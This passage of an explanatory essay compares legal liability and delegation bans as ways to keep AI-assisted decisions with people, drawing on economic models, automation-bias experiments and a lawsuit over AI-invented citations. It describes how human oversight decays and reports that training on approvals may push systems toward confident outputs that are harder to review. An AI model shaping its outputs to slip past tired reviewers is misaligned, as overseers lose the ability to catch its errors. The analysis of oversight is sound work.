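# Legal Responsibility or a Ban: Two Ways to Keep Decisions with People Instead of AI

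## Two ways to reserve a decision for a person, and the economics of each

Artificial intelligence (AI) now takes part in many decisions that people used to make alone, such as whether a bank grants a loan, which treatment a patient receives, and what a lawyer files in court. Many people want some of these decisions to stay with people. AI may make mistakes that a person would catch, those affected may want someone they can question, and a profession that stops making decisions may lose the skill to make them. Lawmakers who share that aim have two main tools. They can let firms use AI but hold a named person or firm legally responsible for the result, or they can forbid handing the decision to AI.

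Economists have compared these tools since the 1980s as liability and safety regulation, mostly without AI in mind. They studied accidents and wanted to keep the combined cost of harm and precaution low. Keeping a person in charge is a different aim, but the same rule can serve both as long as people catch enough errors that machines miss. As the machines improve, the two aims require different rules.

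### The terms

Decision authority is the power to settle a matter. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. When AI is involved in a decision, a person has *formal authority* if the law assigns the decision to them, and *effective authority* if their own judgment can change the outcome. A loan officer has formal authority if every loan needs her signature. She also has effective authority if her own reading of the file can change who gets the money. If she signs whatever the software recommends, without a review that could change it, she is *rubber-stamping*, and the software in effect decides.

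A *liability assignment* is a rule that holds an identified person or firm responsible for the consequences of an AI-assisted decision, through damages, sanctions or loss of a licence. For example, an engineer who signs AI-drafted plans for a bridge must pay if it collapses. A *delegation ban* forbids giving a decision to AI whether or not harm follows, as when a statute lets only a judge pass sentence. A *sole-reliance ban* is weaker because it lets AI make recommendations but forbids acting on them without a person's review. An employer could let software rank its staff but could not dismiss anyone until a manager had reviewed the case. *Competitive pressure* is the cost or speed advantage that a firm, professional or state gives up by keeping people deciding while rivals automate. An insurer that pays adjusters for an hour's work on each claim faces this pressure when a rival uses software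 to settle claims in a minute.

A liability rule does not specify how to decide. The engineer may read every line of the plans or none, and the rule affects her only through what she stands to lose. Whether that is enough to make her review the plans carefully depends on costs and probabilities.

### How liability gives a firm a reason to check

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of the theory. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) sets out the two basic forms of liability. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under the negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the courts expect, a level called the standard of care. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The best level of care for society is the one that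 minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the firm bears both parts of that sum, so it chooses this level out of self-interest. Under negligence it also chooses this level, provided that the courts have set the standard there, because a firm that meets the standard pays no damages.

A court needs to observe only the harm to apply strict liability, but to apply negligence it must know what care the firm took and what care was worth taking. Negligence also restricts the amount of activity less than strict liability does, because a firm that meets the negligence standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen and so has no reason to limit the number of decisions it makes.

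Liability can lead a firm to keep a person in the process even when no law orders it to. Suppose a firm decides claims with the help of AI. A careful review by a person costs $20 a decision, and a rubber stamp costs $2. Without the careful review, 1% of decisions cause a harm of $10,000; with it, 0.5% do. The review therefore avoids $50 of expected harm per decision for an extra $18. If liability is strict and every victim recovers in full, the review also cuts the firm's expected damages from $100 to $50 a decision, so the firm saves money by reviewing.

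### Four conditions

That result depends on conditions that often don't hold. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) named four factors that determine whether a society should rely on liability or on direct rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

Private parties usually know their own circumstances better than an official does. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), assumes that each party knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how such harms are distributed across all parties. The regulator's best option is then a single standard set at the level of care that suits the average risk, so low-risk parties take too much care and high-risk parties too little. Suppose half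 the claims in the example could do $1,000 of harm and half $19,000, which keeps the average at $10,000. Review would avoid $5 of expected harm on each small claim and $95 on each large one, so a firm under full liability would review only the large claims. A rule requiring human review of every claim would waste $13 on each small one.

Shavell also extends the model to a case in which the regulator knows something about the danger that the parties do not. A standard can then correct for parties who underestimate the danger. Software that many firms buy from one supplier may fit this case. A bank knows its borrowers but may have little idea how often the scoring system errs, and a supervisor who collects reports from fifty banks may know more.

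*Whether the injurer can pay.* A party that cannot pay the full damages for a harm is *judgment-proof*, and the threat of damages does not fully deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. Such parties take too little care, and under strict liability they also enter risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. If the firm in the example could pay at most $3,000 on a claim, review would save it only $15 in expected damages, less than the $18 it costs, and the firm would stop reviewing. Review saves the firm money only if it could pay more than $3,600. With software, a single flaw can harm many people at once, and all their claims must then be paid from the same assets. Some harms, such as those from a mistaken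 nuclear launch, are too large for any court to remedy.

How much regulation this explains is open to dispute. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that the argument fits small firms best, whereas governments often regulate large corporations with ample resources and insurance. Their own explanation is that courts make mistakes. If judges sometimes hold a safe firm liable, the risk of litigation discourages useful activity, and a regulator can restore it by ruling early on who needs to take precautions. Court error may also lead a firm to keep a human reviewer it no longer needs, as protection against a mistaken finding of negligence. If a regulator certified the software as safe, and this shielded its users from lawsuits, they would no longer have that reason to employ a reviewer.

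*Whether victims are likely to sue.* Shavell's 1983 paper notes that victims may not sue when a harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly over many people. His 2008 survey adds that nobody sues when the suit would cost more than the harm. Automated decisions can cause all of these kinds of harm. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her does not know whom to sue, and if she does learn it, her loss may be smaller than a lawyer's fee. If only one victim in five recovers damages from the firm with the 1% risk, the firm's expected damages are $20 without review and $10 with it. Review now saves the firm $10 but costs $18, so the firm stops reviewing, although review would still avoid $50 of harm.

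The textbook remedy is to raise damages to h divided by q, where h is the harm and q is the probability that victims recover. This restores the full incentive, which here means awards of $50,000 for a $10,000 harm, but it works only if the firm has $50,000. Shavell's 1983 model combines the two weaknesses. A party with assets y behaves as though the harm were q × min(h, y), the probability of suit times the smaller of the harm and the party's assets. In the example, no one reviews unless that product exceeds $3,600.

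Negligence is more robust than strict liability here. Careful firms owe no damages, so a firm that skips the review stands to pay for every accident that leads to a suit, including those a review would have missed. If one victim in five recovers, skipping the review saves $18 but brings $20 in expected damages, so keeping the reviewer is still narrowly worthwhile. If the court awards damages only for accidents that a review would have prevented, expected damages fall back to $10 and the firm drops the reviewer. Shavell argues that the judgment-proof problem is generally less severe under negligence because the incentive is sharper.

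According to Shavell's 2008 survey, a number of estimates put the administrative cost of lawsuits at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But a court acts only when something has gone wrong. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, uses the example of restaurants and fire sprinklers. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the long-term risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Checking whether a restaurant has one costs $500, and a regulator who inspects every restaurant spends that on each. Under negligence, a court checks only after a fire. Since the threat of a lawsuit has led restaurants to install sprinklers, the chance of a fire is 1%, and the expected cost of checking is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant. Inspecting restaurants at random narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The model assumes that courts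 and regulators never err and that everyone can pay what they owe. Shavell says he doesn't think such assumptions are realistic, but they serve to isolate a single difference between the two systems.

Based on these four factors, Shavell defended the broad division he saw in existing law, which leaves ordinary accidents mainly to liability and adds direct rules for serious hazards to health and the environment. In his model, using both is best in most cases. When liability is imperfect but still deters some harm, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because liability will lead the more dangerous parties to take more care than the standard requires. When liability deters very little, it adds nothing, and regulation should be used alone. When every victim recovers in full, liability is sufficient without regulation.

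### When the machine gets better

So far human review has been worth its cost, and the difficulty has been getting firms to pay for it. Suppose the AI improves and the risk without review falls from 1% to 0.6%, while the risk with review stays at 0.5%. Review now avoids only $10 of expected harm but still costs an extra $18, so a firm that must pay every victim in full will drop it. Liability is still working in the economists' sense, because the firm's choice keeps total cost lowest, but the person has lost effective authority over the decision. Review stops being worth its cost once the unreviewed risk falls below 0.68%, well before the AI alone is as safe as the AI with a reviewer.

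A ban, by contrast, keeps the review in place as long as the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds $18. At the new level of risk, however, the ban costs society $8 more per decision than it saves. If victims also recover their losses in full, liability supplies $10 of the incentive, so an expected penalty of just over $8 is enough. This extends Shavell's argument for combining liability with regulation to a different aim.

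| Situation | Expected harm that review avoids | What the firm saves by reviewing | Extra cost of review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk without review, every victim recovers | $50 | $50 | $18 | Firm reviews |
| 1% risk, one victim in five recovers | $50 | $10 | $18 | Firm rubber-stamps |
| 0.6% risk, every victim recovers | $10 | $10 | $18 | Firm rubber-stamps |
| 0.6% risk, ban alone | $10 | The expected penalty | $18 | Firm reviews if the penalty exceeds $18 |

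A recent model built for generative AI leads to much the same conclusion. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study a professional who may buy an AI system, act on its recommendation, and put effort into checking it. The check catches a false output only some of the time. The developer can invest in accuracy, but the buyer cannot see how much. Making the professional liable gives the right incentive to check, while making the developer liable gives it a reason to improve the product. The economists find that it is better to make the professional liable only where checking the output is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough, supervision is no longer needed and liability should move to the developer. Before that point, better technology can do harm in their model by ending supervision while it is still worthwhile.

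Some firms may keep people deciding for their own reasons. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models an employer who weighs the AI's closer fit with the employer's wishes against the need to motivate a worker to find the best choice. An employer who wants that effort is more likely to leave the decision with the worker and to invest less in the AI's reliability. This is plausible, since few people study a file closely if they expect the software to overrule them. But this motive protects the worker only while the employer values the effort more than the AI's closer fit.

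### Prices and sanctions

The legal scholar Robert Cooter's distinction between prices and sanctions helps explain why the two rules differ. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) argues that lawyers tend to see law as a set of commands backed by threats, that economists tend to see it as a set of charges for harmful conduct, and that each group overlooks what the other sees. An unsigned notice of the article in the journal *Regulation*, *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), summarises his definitions: a price is money due for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. A little more of a priced activity costs a little more, but even a small step from permitted into forbidden conduct brings the full penalty.

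A modest change in a price therefore changes what many people do, because many are close to indifferent. Modestly changing a sanction has little effect, since the penalty is usually far more than enough to deter, but people respond strongly if officials change what the law allows. This suggests that when a rule reserves decisions for people, its definition of a sufficient human review will matter more than the size of the fine.

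Cooter also offered a rule for choosing between the two. Officials should set a price when they can measure the harm in each case but do not know how much of the activity is right, and impose a sanction when they know what conduct they want but cannot measure the harm from departing from it. Strict liability is a price because the firm may automate if it pays for the resulting harm. The rule favors a sanction when a legislature wants a person to decide prison sentences, because the legislature knows what conduct it wants but would struggle to put a dollar value on the harm from not having a judge.

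Cooter classifies negligence as a sanction, and its effect on human review depends on where the court sets the standard of care. If courts require review by a person even with the better AI, a firm that skips review saves $18 but faces $60 in expected damages (0.6% of $10,000), so it keeps the reviewer. A court that followed Shavell's definition of proper care would not require a precaution that costs $18 and avoids $10 of harm, so the firm would drop the reviewer. Negligence can therefore act like a ban for as long as judges keep requiring review.

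Liability protects against harm but doesn't protect the person's role, so a liable firm keeps a human decider only while the human is the cheaper way to avoid damages. A ban protects the role, so the human stays after that point, and society then pays the $8 per decision from the example to have a human decide.

An economist could object that the distinction is artificial, because any suffering people feel when a machine alone decides their case is itself a harm for which a court could award damages. The arithmetic of this objection is sound. If each decision made without a person causes more than $8 of such harm, the ban in the example is worth its cost, and full liability for that harm would also lead the firm to keep the reviewer. But the harm would be small and spread over everyone the firm deals with, including the many people whose cases the machine decided correctly, and hardly anyone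 would sue over $8. Shavell's factors therefore favor direct rules for this kind of harm.

When a ban is enforced by fines, a firm can also choose to break it and pay. If the expected penalty for rubber-stamping is $12, the firm still saves $6 on every decision by breaking the rule, and it may come to treat the fines as a running cost. Bans resist this better when the penalty is something a firm cannot simply budget for, such as losing its licence to operate.

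### Insurance, indemnity and the person who signs

Liability also gives a weaker incentive to take care when the party that bears the loss does not control the care taken. Insurance is the most common example. Suppose the firm in the original example, with its 1% risk, buys full cover. If the insurer can see whether the firm reviews decisions, it will charge $100 a decision without review and $50 with it, so the firm still has the same incentive to review. If the insurer cannot see this, the premium is the same either way and the firm saves nothing by reviewing. For this reason, insurers usually leave part of each loss with the customer. In the example, the firm must bear more than 36% of each loss before review is worth its cost. If it bears only 30%, review saves it $15 a decision, which is less than review costs, so the firm stops reviewing.

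Much therefore depends on what an insurer can observe. Shavell notes that insurers can easily verify a physical safety device and will adjust the premium for it, but that conduct is harder to observe, such as how well a utility trains the operators of a nuclear plant. Human review is also conduct, so an insurer may confirm that a reviewer kept the file open for ten minutes but will have trouble establishing that she thought about it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, makes the related point that the capacity to oversee an AI system is invisible in the system's output and decays just when the system works well. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, and the model in the preprint rests on calibrated figures, so its numerical results call for caution.

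This is not a reason for a state to forbid liability insurance. Shavell argues in the 2008 survey that selling it is generally desirable even where it makes injurers less careful, because it protects them from risk and victims are still fully compensated, although the argument needs changing where injurers are judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe). His argument considers money and risk, but not who makes the decision. Withdrawing insurance also would not reliably bring human reviewers back. Bauer describes insurance exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and treats them as limiting a provider to credibly promising only what its own capital can cover. A firm with large assets would then have more reason to check its AI's work, but a firm with few assets would be judgment-proof.

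An employer's indemnity, a promise to pay whatever its employee owes, has the same effect on the employee as full insurance. Whether this matters depends on who controls how carefully the work is done. If the employer sets the staffing and the deadlines, making it pay gives it a reason to improve them. Shavell lists liability for those with some control over the injurer among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem. But if an individual was named so that they would have a personal reason to check the decision, the indemnity removes that reason.

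Suppliers of AI also offer indemnities. De Chiara and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material that its AI software generates. They suggest that such a promise can encourage adoption and commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement. Their model also implies that users who can pass the liability on have less reason to check. But a professional cannot pass on every loss. In the same model, a decision that turns out badly damages the professional's reputation no matter who pays the victim. Similarly, an indemnity cannot restore a lost licence.

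The weakest arrangement may be one that holds a person responsible but doesn't let her set the workload. In theory, whoever is liable chooses the level of care. But a firm could appoint a reviewer, give her $2 worth of time for each decision, which is too little for a $20 review, and leave her liable for the harm. If she signs 5,000 decisions a year, each with a 1% risk of harm, she is liable for about 50 harms, or $500,000, which few employees could pay. If she understood the risk and could easily leave, she would demand higher wages or more time, and the firm would bear the cost after all. Without that bargaining power, she becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Even ample time may not be enough, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own check would show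 it to be wrong.

### Does a ban level the field?

Supporters of bans also argue that competition forces firms to automate decisions they would rather leave to people, once their rivals do so. A ban would remove that pressure, they say, because it applies to all the firms at once.

One reply is that liability can also bind all rivals equally. In the original example with full recovery, a firm that drops its reviewers saves $18 a decision but pays $50 more in damages, so automating gives no rival an advantage over a firm that keeps them. If only one victim in five recovers, the added damages average $10 a decision, so every firm gains $8 by dropping review and can be expected to do so. All firms face the same liability in both cases, but the strength of that liability determines whether keeping or dropping review is more profitable.

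The reply doesn't account for the judgment-proof problem. Rivals under the same rule may differ in how much they have to lose. Under strict liability, a solvent firm that reviews has an expected cost of $70 per decision, $20 for the review and $50 in damages. A rival that rubber-stamps and could pay no more than $1,000 on any claim has an expected cost of $12. The same liability rule therefore favours the firm with the least to lose. A ban that both firms obey raises the rival's cost to $25, but most of the gap remains because it comes mainly from damages the rival will never pay. To close the rest, a legislature would have to require minimum assets or compulsory insurance.

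Enforcement is the other difficulty with a ban. The expected penalty for breaking it is the fine times the probability of detection. If an inspector checks one decision in 1,000, the fine has to exceed $18,000 to outweigh an $18 saving, and the firm with $1,000 cannot pay it. Fines can therefore run into the judgment-proof problem as easily as damages do. If the inspector checked one decision in 20, a fine of just over $360 would be enough. But if each check cost $500, as in Shavell's sprinkler case, inspections would cost $25 per decision, more than the review itself. Making compliance a condition of doing business, as in Shavell's 1983 model, avoids part of the problem, but the inspector must still find the violation.

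A poorly enforced ban can even put the firms that obey it at a disadvantage. They spend $20 a decision while firms that evade the ban spend $2, so evaders have an $18 advantage. Foreign rivals that inspectors cannot reach have the same advantage if they can serve the same customers. Liability has a similar limit where courts cannot reach a foreign firm's assets. The argument from competition therefore holds best where violations are easy to see and every serious rival needs a licence from the same authority. These conclusions are deduced from models with convenient assumptions, and evidence from real markets is needed to determine how often the conditions are met.

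Violations of a full delegation ban are easier to see than violations of a sole-reliance ban. An inspector enforcing the first can look for software where there should be none. Under a sole-reliance ban, the software is lawful and a person has signed, so the inspector has to find out whether the person really reviewed the decision before signing. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act raises this problem. As Bauer reads it, the article requires that a person be able to override the system, not just be present. A regulator can observe only procedure, such as who had the task and what training they received, and a firm that spends $2 on a decision can produce those records about as easily as a firm that spends $20.

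## Whether being held responsible makes people check the machine

Both approaches depend on an assumption made in the examples so far, that a reviewer with enough time will catch some of the machine's errors. If she approves whatever the software recommends, assigning liability only settles who pays afterwards, and a ban on relying solely on the software only adds her signature to its recommendation. Psychologists began testing the assumption in the 1990s, mainly in simulated cockpits, because pilots already worked with automated systems.

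### What people miss when they have an automated aid

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but that the other instruments were always right.

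The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Psychologists call this mistake an *omission error*. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Following such a recommendation is a *commission error*, and only one student made none.

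The students thought the aid was about 81% reliable, when it was really 94%, and still let it replace their own check. They did better overall with the aid, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 without it. So a person can perform better with a machine's help and still be a poor check on the machine, and a firm that counts only total errors would not notice the problem.

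### Holding people accountable

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people make fewer of these errors when they expect to have to justify themselves. Students again did a simulated flight task with an imperfect aid. A comparison group was not held accountable for anything. Each of the other students had to answer for one thing, which was either their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their speed, or how well they tracked the target. Accountability reduced omission and commission errors when students had to answer for overall performance or accuracy, but not when they had to answer for speed or tracking.

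What a person is held responsible for therefore matters. An employer may name a claims reviewer as responsible for accurate decisions but rate her each month on how many files she closes. This gives her a daily incentive to work fast despite her legal duty to be accurate, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that accountability for speed makes anyone check more. The experiment is also more than 25 years old, and its students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge. Checking an AI system's diagnosis or legal analysis takes far longer, so people need a stronger incentive to do it.

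Accountability had less effect on experienced professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised airliners in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots also already risk their licences and their lives on their decisions, so having to answer a researcher's questions may have added little. If that explains the result, new liability will have the least effect on professionals who already carry a lot of it.

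Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier experiments on accountability in work with automation, and in both a researcher was present as an authority figure. Wilkins removed the authority figure and had 40 people play a resource-management game with a computer partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared with the partner and in both players' scores. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) describes an experiment of the same size and kind in which the accountable players shared more and took longer over their decisions. The prospect of an interview can evidently change behaviour even when no authority figure is present. But the game rewarded cooperation with the machine,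 so we can learn little from it about whether accountability helps people catch the machine's mistakes.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment closer to how offices now use AI, in which participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. One group received general information about the system, another was told that it could make errors, and another was told that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who checked more also tended to pick more suitable applicants. The warning about errors led people to check more but, contrary to what the researchers expected, telling people they were responsible did not.

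One way to reconcile these results is that people respond to expecting to explain themselves, and much less to being told they are responsible. Putting a name on a form is more like being told. Liability could work more like the interview, but the interview took place within hours, while a lawsuit may come years later or, as Shavell's analysis of unlikely suits implies, never. None of these experiments exposed anyone to damages or the loss of a licence. Mock-jury studies of radiologists measure how jurors assign blame, not how carefully doctors read scans.

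The effect of accountability also depends on whom people answer to. Wilkins cites a review of research on accountability between people, which found the largest benefits when people knew before deciding that they would have to justify themselves but did not know to whom. A reviewer knows her manager well, and if he wants the queue cleared, approval is the easiest decision to justify to him.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, but also with the task and the interface. This seems to fit the experiments. Holding people accountable for accuracy can make them check more, at least for a short time and when checking is easy. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

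### Why checking decays

There are reasons to expect a reviewer's checking to get worse if she does the same job for years. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) set out these reasons for AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps and ask a user to approve some of them. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", drawing on earlier research and reporting no new experiment.

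Reviewers start to check less carefully because the machine gets better. In the earlier example, careful review cuts the risk of harm from 1% to 0.5%, so a reviewer who handles 5,000 files a year prevents about 25 harms. When the software improves and the risk without review falls to 0.6%, she prevents about five a year, or one every ten weeks. She learns from experience to expect the next file to be fine, and it usually is. She may even be right to relax if she considers only her own time, because most of her effort now changes nothing.

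A reviewer may also have too much material to check properly. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, 5,000 reviews take about 1,670 hours, close to a full working year. If the software doubles the number of files and the firm hires nobody, the reviewer has ten minutes for each. Agents add to the work because the reviewer has to follow their reasoning, plans and tool use as well as check the final product. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce all this faster than people can meaningfully review it.

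Users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. They also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. People keep using these shortcuts because they are sensible most of the time. Users also want the task finished, which gives them a reason not to object when they should.

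Finally, people lose the skill they need to object. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready she is when it fails. A loan officer who has read only the software's summaries for five years may no longer notice what is odd about a set of accounts. A younger colleague who has never assessed a loan without software may never have acquired the skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies linking sustained use of AI to weaker vigilance and analytical thinking. They also cite initial evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this falls far short of showing that a professional has lost the ability to review a file.

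They add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the system did well and train it accordingly. If tired users approve confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which are harder to review critically, training may make the system produce more of them. The researchers say this could happen without any developer intending it.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the plan is still unfolding. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The tools do differ in this way, but the claim that people won't adapt is a prediction.

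Liability gives the reviewer a reason to resist routine approval, but it does not give her more time or restore a skill she has lost. Both depend more on her employer.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, is about what happens to a person who stays responsible for a machine after she can no longer check it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator similarly absorbs blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

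One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish emphasises that automation had left pilots with little practice flying by hand and then returned control to them in a crisis. Critics have made a similar argument about the safety driver in Uber's fatal test-car crash.

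The argument is about incentives as well as fairness. The manufacturer and the employer have less reason to fix the design or staffing that made an error likely if the public and the courts blame the operator. A rule that names a person to hold responsible can therefore make the system less safe. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

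Operators may also stop feeling responsible. Cummings argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that a decision aid can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their actions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but an AI system blocked up to five of them as unsafe, so different groups could choose from six, four, two or one. In the last emergency every action led to a crash, and afterwards participants rated how responsible they felt.

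Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. The groups with two, four and six did not differ significantly, and every group held the developer about equally responsible. People apparently felt responsible as long as they had some choice. This might reassure a designer who wants to block dangerous options, but a firm could also preserve the feeling with a token alternative, and Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. Only the single-option group made better decisions than the others. The experiment cannot show whether people who feel responsible catch more of an AI system's errors, because it measured feelings in a simulation without real consequences, and the AI never blocked the correct action before the final emergency.

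A reviewer whose work consists of pressing the one available button can lose the sense of responsibility that might have made her check the machine. A court can still hold her liable, because liability does not require her to feel responsible.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and then submit the justification and evidence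 to public review.

His argument counts most against sole-reliance bans, because they allow the software on the assumption that a person's review will make it safe. If the review doesn't work, the ban lets the software effectively make the decision, which it appears to prevent. Neither a full delegation ban nor strict liability depends on this assumption, since a full ban doesn't allow the software to be used this way and strict liability compensates the victim whether or not anyone checked.

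The European Union's AI Act partly recognises the problem by requiring providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties, because the bias also arises from a reviewer's motivation and the organisation she works in, which the provider does not control. They add that the bias would be hard to prove in a given case, because many decisions have no known correct answer to compare with the reviewer's.

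### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Defenders of human review can reply that it fails because of problems an employer could fix. The employer could limit the number of files per reviewer, have reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's output, and train them to find the machine's errors. The evidence for these remedies is uneven.

Experiments support having the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the AI's recommendation, so that it cannot anchor her thinking. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think before they accept an answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) surveys the research and reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. It also preserves some skill, since the reviewer keeps doing the task. But if she does the whole task herself every time, the AI saves the firm little or no labour, and a competitor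 that omits this step gains an advantage. Reviewers might also welcome dropping this step, since Mitchell and colleagues note early signs that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

Evidence also supports some kinds of training. Kupfer and colleagues' warning about system errors made people check more, which gives some support to the AI Act's awareness duty. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A trained reviewer may therefore get better at rejecting bad recommendations but still overlook problems the software never flagged. In the same experiment, two-person crews made as many of both errors as people working alone, so requiring a second person to sign off is not an obvious solution.

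The case for workload limits is mostly common sense. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, but they do not test them. Giving a reviewer two minutes for a 20-minute review must defeat the purpose. But even 20 minutes might not be enough, because the students in the flight simulator missed events they had time to see.

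Having the AI explain its output is a popular alternative, with mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when verifying the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This suggests that human review is more likely to work for decisions where the output is easy to check. A reviewer can look up a quotation in a minute, but she cannot quickly verify a prediction that a stranger will commit a crime in the next two years.

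Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in the AI's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. They have not tested this as a remedy, but it could help insurers and regulators tell whether a review was real, which they cannot currently do. If a reviewer catches only 10 of 40 planted errors, her employer knows that her approval is weak evidence that the output is correct, even if the paperwork is complete. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases, though, and Mitchell and colleagues caution that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance that employers could use for other purposes.

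Liability could discourage firms from testing whether their reviewers catch the machine's errors. If a test shows that reviewers miss most errors, the next plaintiff could use the results against the firm. A firm that never tests can say that it relied on qualified staff. A legislature could remove that advantage by making the tests compulsory.

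## Court filings and arbitration: a lawyer's signature and a ban on delegating

An invented court case is one of the easiest AI errors to catch, because a lawyer only has to look up the citation, and if the case doesn't exist, the error is indisputable. Lawyers also have a personal reason to check, because courts hold them responsible for what they file. Liability should therefore be more likely to make people check AI's work in court filings than in most other settings.

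### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every filing. By presenting a filing, a lawyer certifies that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they cite, and so confirm that they exist. The duty is the same whether the lawyer, a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote the draft.

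Rule 11 assigns liability under a standard closer to negligence than to strict liability. A lawyer who makes a reasonable inquiry and still gets the law wrong has not broken the rule. In New York's federal courts, a judge who raises the matter on her own initiative must also find bad faith. Bad faith includes conscious avoidance, which means the lawyer suspected that something was false and chose not to find out. The sanction must be no heavier than needed for deterrence.

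### From invented cases to a lost lawsuit

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla dealt with a lawyer whom repeated warnings did not deter. The toy company Flycatcher had sued Affable and other businesses for trademark infringement. In June 2025 Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed the errors and gave Feldman a chance to withdraw the brief. When Feldman didn't, MacMull told the court.

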